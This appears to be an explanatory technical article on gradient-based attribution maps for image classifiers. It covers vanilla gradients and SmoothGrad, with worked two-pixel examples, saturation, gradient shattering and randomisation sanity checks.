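# Vanilla gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad under randomisation tests

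## Image classifiers, gradients and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Most classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network, called weights, but nobody can tell from reading them why a particular picture was put in a particular class. Attribution methods partly explain this by giving every pixel a score for how much it mattered to the output. The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are three widely used attribution methods, and all of them start from the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing such methods by replacing either the trained weights or the training labels with random values and checking whether the scores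 change. If the scores stay the same, they cannot depend on what the network learned.

### From pixels to logits

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function called the activation. The usual activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

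Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a whole network as one nested formula. For three layers it reads:

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the list of pixel values, each W holds a layer's weights, each b holds its biases, and φ is the activation function. Without φ, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

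Convolutional layers, the standard first stages of many image classifiers, fit the same formula. They slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and use the same weights at every position. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes in all the outputs of the previous layer. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Its last layer had 1,000 outputs, one per class.

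Those last outputs are the logits, the raw scores of the classes, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function can turn the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods often work on the logit instead, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason when they were generating artificial images to represent a class. For example, if the logits are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 73%. If the dog logit drops to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 88%, although the cat logit has not changed.

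### What a derivative says about a pixel

If a classifier were a weighted sum of pixels, its weights would show how important each pixel is. A pixel with a weight of 0.5 would add 0.5 to the logit for every unit of brightness, in any picture. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, because the ReLU units switch on and off as the picture changes.

The partial derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount and all the others stay fixed. If it is positive, slightly brightening the pixel raises the class's score. If it is negative, brightening lowers the score, and if it is zero, a tiny change makes no difference. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives, one per input number. Simonyan and colleagues describe it as a local stand-in for the weights of a linear classifier, because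 close to the picture in question the network behaves approximately like a weighted sum with the gradient as its weights. This approximation may not hold for larger changes, such as blacking the pixel out entirely.

One could estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel in turn and rerunning the network, at a cost of 150,528 extra runs for the picture above. Backpropagation gets the exact values much more cheaply, by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. The steps are easiest to see in a network with a single hidden layer, which Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes as a weighted sum of activations. With ReLU as the activation, the network and its partial derivative for pixel i are:

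f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ × [1 if wⱼ·x + bⱼ > 0, otherwise 0] × wⱼᵢ

The gradient calculation starts at the output, which hidden unit j influences through its weight aⱼ. This weight passes back through the unit's ReLU unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero if it was negative. The result is multiplied by wⱼᵢ, the weight connecting pixel i to the unit, and the products are summed over all hidden units. In a deeper network, these steps repeat layer by layer. Guided backpropagation, which will serve as a comparison, also sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, so its result is no longer a true gradient.

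A single backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) contrasts this with working forwards from the inputs, which takes one pass per input. Training uses the same algorithm to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, which are then updated, whereas attribution keeps the weights fixed and computes derivatives with respect to the picture.

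### Attribution maps and their display

An attribution map is an array the size of the input image that gives each pixel a score for its importance to one output of the model. It is also called a saliency map, sensitivity map or pixel attribution map. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function of the input and the model. Randomisation tests rely on this definition, since they keep the input fixed, change the model, and measure how much of the map stays the same.

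For colour images, the gradient has three values per pixel, which must be merged into one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three. A map can show absolute values, so that bright spots mark pixels with a strong influence in either direction, or it can keep the sign by using a diverging colour scale, such as red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. Adebayo and colleagues used both kinds of display, after rescaling every map to lie between −1 and 1.

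In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value depends on the images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient consistently means that more white at that pixel would support the class. For ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark background are both balls, but the gradients on the two balls have opposite signs. They also noticed that a few pixels tend to have gradients so much larger than the rest that the map looks almost entirely black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile.

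These choices can affect whether two maps count as similar, even though they have nothing to do with either network. For example, taking absolute values makes two maps with the same magnitudes but opposite signs everywhere look identical, although they imply opposite changes to each pixel's brightness.

### Why there is usually no correct map

There are no right answers for the attribution maps of ordinary photographs, so a method cannot be evaluated by comparing its maps with them. Wang and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of equations. There is one prediction to explain but a separate unknown score for every input number, so infinitely many maps fit unless one adds further requirements. Researchers do not agree on these requirements, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that existing methods give inconsistent maps for the same model and input.

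One way to evaluate an attribution map is to draw a box around the object by hand and measure how much of the score falls inside it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that the surroundings sometimes matter to the prediction. In their example, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the leaf under the insect also received high scores. A method that ignored the leaf would do better on the box measure but might describe the network less accurately. Another way is to alter the highest-scored pixels and measure how far the output falls, but it may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything the network met in training. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would show whether a map looks wrong because of the method, the model (which may really be relying on something silly) or the altered picture.

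Artificial images are a partial exception. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built grey-scale images of 64 by 64 pixels in which the class depended on T-shaped and L-shaped blocks laid over a background. Because they had placed the blocks themselves, they knew which pixels carried information about the class. They compared sixteen attribution methods with maps that did not use the classifier, including the output of a simple edge filter. In two of their four kinds of problem, when the background was smoothly varying noise, the edge filter outperformed nearly every attribution method. They acknowledge that a network may classify correctly using only some of the informative pixels, in which case a map that omitted the rest would be correct.

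### The edge detector as a warning

An edge detector marks the places in a picture where brightness changes sharply. A common one is the Laplace filter, which in its simplest form adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. If all five pixels have the value 5, the result is 0. If one neighbour has the value 9 instead, the result is 4. Applied to a whole photograph, the filter leaves flat areas blank and traces outlines. The calculation doesn't involve a classifier, a class or training data.

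Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output on three photographs with the maps that several attribution methods produced for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised. This likeness could mislead people because the object in a photograph usually has a clear outline, so a tracing of edges often lands on what a person expects the network to be using. Somebody who sees the outline of a bird highlighted next to the label "junco" will probably take it as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias, and some evidence suggests that expertise does not protect against it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies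 with human participants, cites work in which AI experts used such maps to look for faults in a model, found an apparent problem in a few examples, and stopped searching for others.

An attribution map that resembles an edge image may still be accurate, because the network might depend on outlines. To find out whether the map reflects the model, one has to change the model while keeping the image the same.

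Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs under different conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a clue to the class. In another, it appeared on half of each and gave no clue. The networks trained with the clue used it. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, with 1 being perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs. With all five attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients, pixels under the watermark scored about twice the average for the picture, but whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in this measure. The maps looked much like the output of a Laplace filter.

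However, the comparison used absolute values, so it could not detect differences in the signs of the scores. Edges also do not fully explain the integrated gradients result. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, the absolute output of the Laplace filter stayed the same, but integrated gradients no longer gave the watermark extra weight. Much of that extra weight must therefore have come from the raw pixel values.

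Some researchers now guard against this problem by comparing attribution maps with controls that do not depend on the classifier. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that flags AI-generated product photographs, using three such controls: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the edges of the picture. They accept an attribution map only if deleting the pixels it highlights changes the classifier's score more than deleting those highlighted by the best control. On one of their classifiers, which labelled nearly every edited photograph as real, no map did better than random noise. On the classifier they chose in the end, twelve of seventeen maps did better than random noise for edited photographs, and eight did for fully generated ones.

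### A two-pixel example

The three methods are easier to compare on a classifier small enough to work out by hand. Take a picture with two pixels, x1 and x2, where 0 is black and larger numbers are brighter, and a network with a single logit:

f(x1, x2) = w1·h(x1) + w2·h(x2), with h(t) = min(t, 1)

The function h comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used a network with one input and one ReLU, 1 − ReLU(1 − t), to show how a gradient can mislead. This equals min(t, 1). When t is below 1, the ReLU gives 1 − t, and subtracting that from 1 leaves t. When t is above 1, the ReLU gives 0, which leaves 1. So f is a ReLU network with one hidden unit per pixel.

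Let the trained weights be w1 = w2 = 1 and the image be (2, 0), a bright pixel beside a black one. Then h(2) = 1 and h(0) = 0, so f = 1. Integrated gradients also requires a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. Here, the black image is (0, 0), where f = 0.

The example is useful because h rises one for one with the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond 1. The bright pixel, at 2, is in the flat part, so changing its brightness to 1.5 or 3 would leave the logit the same. Turning the pixel black, however, would lower the logit from 1 to 0. Most people would say that this pixel is responsible for the whole output, even though small changes to it have no effect. Randomising the classifier means drawing new values for w1 and w2 while keeping h, which represents the network's architecture,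 fixed.

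## The vanilla gradient

The vanilla gradient is the simplest of the three methods. The score of pixel i for class c is the partial derivative of that class's logit with respect to the pixel, computed at the picture in question:

Mᵢ(x) = ∂f_c(x) / ∂xᵢ

Here f_c is the logit of class c, usually the class that the network predicts. The formula has no baseline or noise level to set, but the user has to decide how to merge the colour channels and whether to differentiate the logit or the probability.

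### Where the method comes from

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability. Most earlier methods ranked the input features once for a whole data set, whereas a gradient can differ from case to case. One test used a classifier that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures promote mutations, and nine of the ten had positive gradients across the test compounds. Epoxides were one of the nine, but their gradients were close to zero in steroids. This matched an established finding that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides, and a single ranking for all chemicals would have missed this exception.

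Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks and photographs, using the logit instead of the probability. They treated the gradient as a set of local weights and used the size of each weight as the pixel's score. A small change to a high-scoring pixel affects the logit more than the same change to a low-scoring one, and they expected the highest-scoring pixels to lie on the object. They tested this in a contest for locating objects in ImageNet photographs. Their program took the top 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, separated the two regions by colour, and drew a box around the object. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on example boxes. Their network was trained only on class labels, so the gradient must carry some information about location, although the colour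 step also helped locate the object.

A colour pixel has three derivatives, and the rule for combining them can change the result. Suppose the derivatives are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, which is 0.5. Adding the three gives −0.2. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) squares each derivative before adding, which gives 0.30. Only the sum without squaring keeps a sign. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues left the absolute gradient out of their comparison of methods in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

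### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. People who look at an attribution map often want to know each pixel's contribution instead, or how much of the output it accounts for.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with the model C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, which predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds $1.05 to the total if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but only the ranking by sensitivity would help someone decide where to put the next dollar. Measuring contribution also requires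 a baseline, which here is investing nothing.

The same distinction applies to pictures. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that partial derivatives indicate what change would make a picture more or less car-like, not what in the picture is evidence for a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a partly hidden rooster. Pixels that cover the bird can get high scores even though they show no part of it, because changing them in the right way would reveal more of the bird and probably raise the "rooster" score.

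Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, in general, no map can measure both sensitivity and contribution, under modest definitions of the two. A ReLU network divides the space of possible pictures into regions, and within each region it computes a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. To measure sensitivity, a map must stay the same as long as the picture stays within one region. To measure contribution, the map and the picture together must be enough to recover the output. A map of D scores cannot generally do both, because the weighted sum for D pixels has D weights and a constant, which is one number more than the map can hold. The vanilla gradient meets the sensitivity requirement and therefore fails the contribution requirement.

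### Saturation

In the two-pixel example, the logit is f = w1·h(x1) + w2·h(x2), where h rises one for one up to 1 and is flat beyond it. At the picture (2, 0), the derivatives are:

∂f/∂x1 = w1 × (slope of h at 2) = w1 × 0 = 0

∂f/∂x2 = w2 × (slope of h at 0) = w2 × 1 = w2

The vanilla gradient is therefore (0, w2), or (0, 1) with the trained weights. These scores correctly measure sensitivity, since brightening the black pixel from 0 to 0.1 would raise the logit from 1 to 1.1, while brightening the other from 2 to 2.1 would not change it. But they reverse the pixels' contributions, because the black pixel gets the entire score although it adds nothing to the logit, and the bright pixel gets zero although it produces the whole logit.

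This is called saturation. A feature has already had its full effect on the output, so small changes in it no longer affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the resulting zero to violate a basic requirement they call Sensitivity(a). If a picture and its baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature should get a non-zero score. The picture (2, 0) and the black image (0, 0) differ only in the first pixel, and their logits are 1 and 0, but the gradient gives that pixel a score of zero. They report that, in practice, this problem leads to high scores on irrelevant parts of photographs.

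Saturation can also involve several inputs at once. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network that amounts to y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough on its own. Hiding inputs one at a time would therefore also fail to show that they matter, and only removing both would show it. Photographs may often be like this. Srinivas and Fleuret note that one can recognise a bicycle with any single pixel missing, but perhaps not with a whole wheel missing.

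Baehrens and colleagues had already discussed zero gradients in 2009. They imagined three clusters of data in a horizontal row, with the middle cluster belonging to a different class from the outer two. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its derivative there is zero, even though horizontal position decides the class. They suggested using second derivatives, which would show that the horizontal direction is important but not whether left or right matters more. Second derivatives do not help where the function is completely flat, as h is beyond 1.

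### Gradient shattering

Vanilla gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with high and low scores side by side. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception v3, gradient-based scores varied more between nearby pixels than scores obtained by covering patches of the picture. The way ReLU units switch on and off probably explains part of this. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. Its derivative is 0 when the input is just below 10 and 1 when it is just above, so an imperceptible change in the input can make the score jump.

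Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) worked out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* how the jumps in the derivatives of a deep network's many ReLUs combine. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path adds the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and nothing otherwise. With one hidden layer, a small change in the input might switch one unit, which adds or removes one term, so the gradient changes gradually. In a deep network, a single unit lies on a huge number of paths, and switching it affects all of them at once.

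Their main calculation compares the gradients for two typical inputs to a network with random weights. They assume that each input activates half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Half of the units active for the first input are then also active for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first input has a (1/2)^L chance of being active for the second. Only shared paths make the two gradients alike, because the random weights on the other paths are unrelated. The correlation between the gradients is therefore 1/2^L, which is below 0.001 at ten layers.

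They also measured the effect in networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk, where neighbouring values are similar, but with 24 it looked like white noise, where they are unrelated. They call this loss of structure gradient shattering. Residual networks, which add each block's input to its output through a "skip connection", shattered much less. In theory, a 100-layer residual network can keep a correlation of 0.7 between gradients if it scales what each block adds down to a tenth, while an ordinary network of that depth has a correlation indistinguishable from zero.

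Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They took the gradients with respect to the pixels for batches of 256 pictures and compared them to pure noise. As depth increased, the gradients came to resemble noise much faster in networks without skip connections than in networks with them.

However, their analysis covers networks before training, and they expected shattering to decrease as a network learns, so it applies most directly to the networks that a full parameter randomisation produces. They also compared gradients between inputs, whereas speckle is variation between the pixels of one map. The link to speckle is therefore an inference. If tiny changes to a picture can greatly change the derivatives, a single map should contain a large component that depends on the exact pixel values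 and has little to do with the object. Averaging over noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does, should reduce this component.

### Logit or probability

Differentiating the probability instead of the logit introduces another form of saturation. For a classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, the derivative of the cat probability p is:

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × (∂f_cat/∂xᵢ − ∂f_dog/∂xᵢ)

With logits of 2 and 1, p is 0.73 and the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.20. With logits of 10 and 1, the classifier is nearly certain and the factor falls to about 0.0001, which shrinks every score in the map almost to zero. The logit gradient does not have this factor, but it leaves out the dog logit, so it cannot distinguish a pixel that favours cats over dogs from one that raises both logits equally.

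This omission matters because, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, adding the same function of the picture to every logit can change the logits' gradients but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding five times the brightness of the top-left pixel to each logit would not affect the classifier's predictions or confidence, but it would raise that pixel's score by 5 in the map of every class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates such an alteration on VGG19, an ImageNet network. The heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper-left corner whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. These heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels, but the same argument applies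 to both.

Nobody tampers with an ordinary classifier in this way, but standard training still allows a shared component because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why logit gradients look so structured. They hypothesised that, as a side effect of training, the logits also come to reflect how likely an image is among images of its class. The gradients became more structured when they trained networks to strengthen this property, and less structured when they trained networks to weaken it.

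*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found no clear convention on whether to use logits, though they gave better localisation for both gradient-based methods and methods that integrate gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and urge researchers to report such choices. Adebayo and colleagues also defined the gradient on the logit.

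### The gradient of a linear model

For a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, the derivative with respect to pixel i is wᵢ, so the gradient map is the list of weights and is the same for every picture. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the map becomes those numbers and looks like white noise. Adebayo and colleagues used this case to explain why one should expect the gradient to pass a parameter randomisation test.

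The guarantee is weaker for a network with ReLU units. Suppose randomisation changes the weights in the two-pixel example from (1, 1) to (−0.5, 0.3). Without the function h, the model would be linear and the map would change from (1, 1) to (−0.5, 0.3). With h, the map at (2, 0) does not depend on w1 and changes from (0, 1) to (0, 0.3). Changing w1 alone would move the logit from 1 to −0.5 but leave the map unchanged.

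Biases are another exception, even in a linear model. Srinivas and Fleuret note that changing the output bias by any amount does not affect the gradient, so the vanilla gradient would fail a randomisation test that replaced only that bias. Passing the usual test means that the map depends on the weights as a whole, but some parameters may still have no effect on it.

### How far a local description reaches

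The gradient of a ReLU network describes the network exactly only until the first unit switches. In the two-pixel example, the map (0, 1) implies that the logit rises steadily as the black pixel brightens, but the rise stops once the pixel reaches 1. Baehrens and colleagues found a similar limit in a classifier that separates handwritten twos from eights. They computed the gradient once for each digit and changed the digit in equal steps along that gradient. This added the missing strokes to some twos, turning them into eights. Some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights, where the local gradient was a poor guide to the distant boundary.

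Relying on the gradient at a single point makes both saturation and noise worse. At (2, 0), the slope of h is zero, but a gradient taken anywhere between 0 and 1 would give the bright pixel a score of w1. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both use gradients from many points. SmoothGrad takes them at random points near the picture to reduce the noise, while integrated gradients takes them along a line from the baseline to include the part where the output was still rising.

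## SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at a single image with the average gradient over many noisy copies of it. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it in 2017 to remove speckle from gradient maps, after noticing that the gradient for a photograph fluctuates strongly under noise too faint for a person to see.

### The procedure and its settings

The user picks a class and adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. One backward pass gives the vanilla gradient M at the noisy picture. The user repeats this N times with fresh noise and averages the N maps:

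SGᵢ(x) = (1/N) Σₖ Mᵢ(x + εₖ)

Here εₖ is the noise added to the k-th copy. The class stays the same for every copy, even if the network would classify some of them differently.

Researchers usually give the noise level as a fraction of the range of pixel values, so 10% noise on values from 0 to 255 means a standard deviation of about 25. Smilkov and colleagues found that 10 to 20% usually gave the best balance, though the ideal level differed from picture to picture. Lower levels left the maps speckled, while higher levels made them lose the structure of the picture. They also found that raising N made the maps smoother, but with little further change beyond about 50 copies.

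They judged these settings by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with. Later researchers have mostly followed their advice closely. For example, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, recommend 5 to 20% noise and about 50 copies. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested attribution methods on artificial scenes in which the relevant objects are known. SmoothGrad did best there with 5% noise and 300 copies, but its accuracy depended heavily on both settings. The settings that give the cleanest-looking map may therefore not give the most accurate one.

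The noise level determines which map the average approaches as the number of noisy copies, N, grows. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that the difference between the average and this map shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

### The gradient of a blurred model

With enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a different model, whose logit at each picture is the average of the original logit over all noisy versions of that picture. Writing E for the average over the noise, the derivation takes two lines:

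f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

∂f_σ(x)/∂xᵢ = E[∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ]

The first line defines the blurred model. The second uses the rule that the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side of this second line. The rule still holds for a ReLU network, despite its kinks, because the network's output doesn't jump at a kink and random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

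Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) reach the same result in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* through convolution, which replaces each value of a function with a weighted average of the values around it. They show that SmoothGrad uses random sampling to estimate the gradient of the network convolved with a Gaussian. They also construct four alternatives to the Gaussian weighting that give valid smoothing methods.

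SmoothGrad smooths the model's logit function rather than the image. It measures how the average logit over a neighbourhood of the image would change if one pixel became slightly brighter, and the user sets the width of that neighbourhood.

The two-pixel example shows how much this decision matters. Since h has slope 1 below 1 and is flat above it, each pixel's SmoothGrad score at (2, 0) is its weight times the probability that its noisy value falls below 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, the bright pixel has to fall by at least one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The black pixel stays below 1 unless it rises by more than one standard deviation, so its probability is 84%. The map is:

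SG(2, 0) ≈ (0.16·w1, 0.84·w2)

The vanilla gradient was (0, w2). SmoothGrad makes the bright pixel's score depend on w1, because some of the noisy copies fall where h still slopes. But with the trained weights of 1, the black pixel still gets the higher score, even though it contributes nothing to the logit.

If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the bright pixel has to fall by two standard deviations, and its score drops to about 0.02·w1. With a very large standard deviation, both probabilities approach one half and the map approaches (0.5·w1, 0.5·w2). Changing the standard deviation can also change the ranking of the pixels. With weights of 3 and 1, the scores are about 0.48 and 0.84 when the standard deviation is 1, but 0.93 and 0.69 when it is 2.

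The number of copies matters less here, but 50 is still not many. With noise of standard deviation 1, the estimate of the bright pixel's 0.16 will typically be off by about 0.05 with 50 copies and about 0.026 with 200.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the dependence on noise level in terms of frequencies. They treat the logit as a sum of waves that rise and fall at different rates as a pixel's value changes. Taking the derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency, which amplifies the fast waves, while averaging over noise suppresses them. Together, the two operations let through a middle band of frequencies, and doubling the noise level halves the band's central frequency. Maps made at different noise levels therefore reflect different parts of the model's behaviour. Mehrpanah et al. prove that SmoothGrad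 maps built from squared gradients can contradict one another when the noise level changes. To reduce this problem, they suggest choosing the level that best matches the model's own frequencies or combining maps from several levels.

### Squares, variances and other maps

Averaging signed gradients can cancel out real effects. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it a score of zero, even though the logit responds to the pixel in every copy. Two variants avoid this by squaring:

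SmoothGrad-Squared: (1/N) Σₖ Mᵢ(x + εₖ)²

VarGrad: (1/N) Σₖ Mᵢ(x + εₖ)² − SGᵢ(x)²

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) describes VarGrad as the variance counterpart of SmoothGrad. VarGrad gives high scores to pixels whose derivatives vary a lot between noisy copies of the input. Neither variant shows whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

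In the two-pixel example, with both weights and the standard deviation equal to 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives (0.16, 0.84), the same as SmoothGrad, because every derivative is either 0 or 1. VarGrad gives about 0.13 to both pixels, because each is exactly one standard deviation from the kink in h and so their derivatives are equally variable.

Papers define SmoothGrad-Squared in different ways. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the average gradient instead of the average of the squared gradients, which would give (0.03, 0.71) in the example. Squaring after averaging gives the same ranking as the absolute SmoothGrad scores and does not prevent cancellation.

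Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, used Taylor series to work out what SmoothGrad and VarGrad compute. For SmoothGrad with many copies, their series begins:

SGᵢ(x) ≈ Mᵢ(x) + (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂²Mᵢ(x)/∂xⱼ² + …

The later terms contain still higher derivatives and higher powers of σ. A Taylor expansion of a Gaussian blur has exactly these terms, so the formula is consistent with smoothing. Seo and colleagues conclude instead that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, because it adds higher-order derivatives to it.

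The series also requires a model with smooth derivatives. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise smooth, and argue that a smooth function can approximate them. The series fails when applied directly to a ReLU network. At (2, 0), all the higher derivatives of the two-pixel model are zero, so the series gives an average map of (0, w2), the same as without noise, but the true average is (0.16·w1, 0.84·w2).

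The result for VarGrad is more useful. VarGrad's series has no term for the gradient at the picture itself, only terms for how the gradient changes around it. A linear model has the same gradient for every picture, so its VarGrad map is blank and would stay blank if its weights were randomised.

Evidence is mixed on whether these variants give better maps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removed the highest-scored pixels from the pictures, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient, and sometimes worse, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. On the artificial scenes of CLEVR-XAI, VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad.

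The same averaging works with nearly any attribution method, so Wang and colleagues class it as a post-processing step. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients and found that the maps became more coherent. Integrated gradients scores sum to the logit at the image minus the logit at the baseline. After averaging over noisy copies, they sum to the average logit of the copies minus the logit at the baseline, which may differ from the sum for the original image.

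### Whether the speckle is an error

The vanilla gradient is the exact derivative of the network, so the speckle in its map is not a calculation error. The name SmoothGrad and the original paper's subtitle, "removing noise by adding noise", nevertheless imply that the speckle is a flaw. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether it reflects how the network works or is an accident of the network's local behaviour, and Bacha and George still considered the question unsettled in 2025.

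An example shows why both views are reasonable. Suppose a logit contains the term 0.001·sin(1000t), where t is the brightness of a pixel. This term never adds more than 0.001 to the logit, so it will almost never affect a prediction, yet its derivative swings between −1 and +1. The vanilla gradient includes that derivative, which may be as large as the contribution from the object in the picture. SmoothGrad with a noise level of only 0.01 removes it almost completely. The term is a real part of the model, but it is irrelevant to anyone asking what would happen if the pixel changed visibly.

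In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that speckle reflects a network's reliance on sharp, high-frequency changes. They trained networks that differed only in their activation function, replacing ReLU with smoother versions, and measured the average spatial frequency of the maps, which is higher for grainier maps. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the vanilla gradient maps of a ReLU network had an average frequency of 0.390 on their scale, and SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286. A network with a smooth activation function had vanilla gradient maps at 0.202, and SmoothGrad hardly changed them. SmoothGrad also made little difference on a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The average frequency there was 0.222 for vanilla gradients and 0.221 for SmoothGrad.

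This is good evidence that the speckle comes from the network, not from how the map is calculated. They treat the difference between the original and smoothed maps as a loss of faithfulness, because the smoothed map explains a substitute model. But the experiment does not show that the network's predictions depend on what SmoothGrad removes, since small, rapid fluctuations in the output can dominate the gradient while barely changing the prediction.

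The way a network is trained also affects its gradient maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms earlier findings that adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to make it fail, leads to sparser maps that change less when noise is added to the picture. Ordinary training gave noisier and more diffuse maps.

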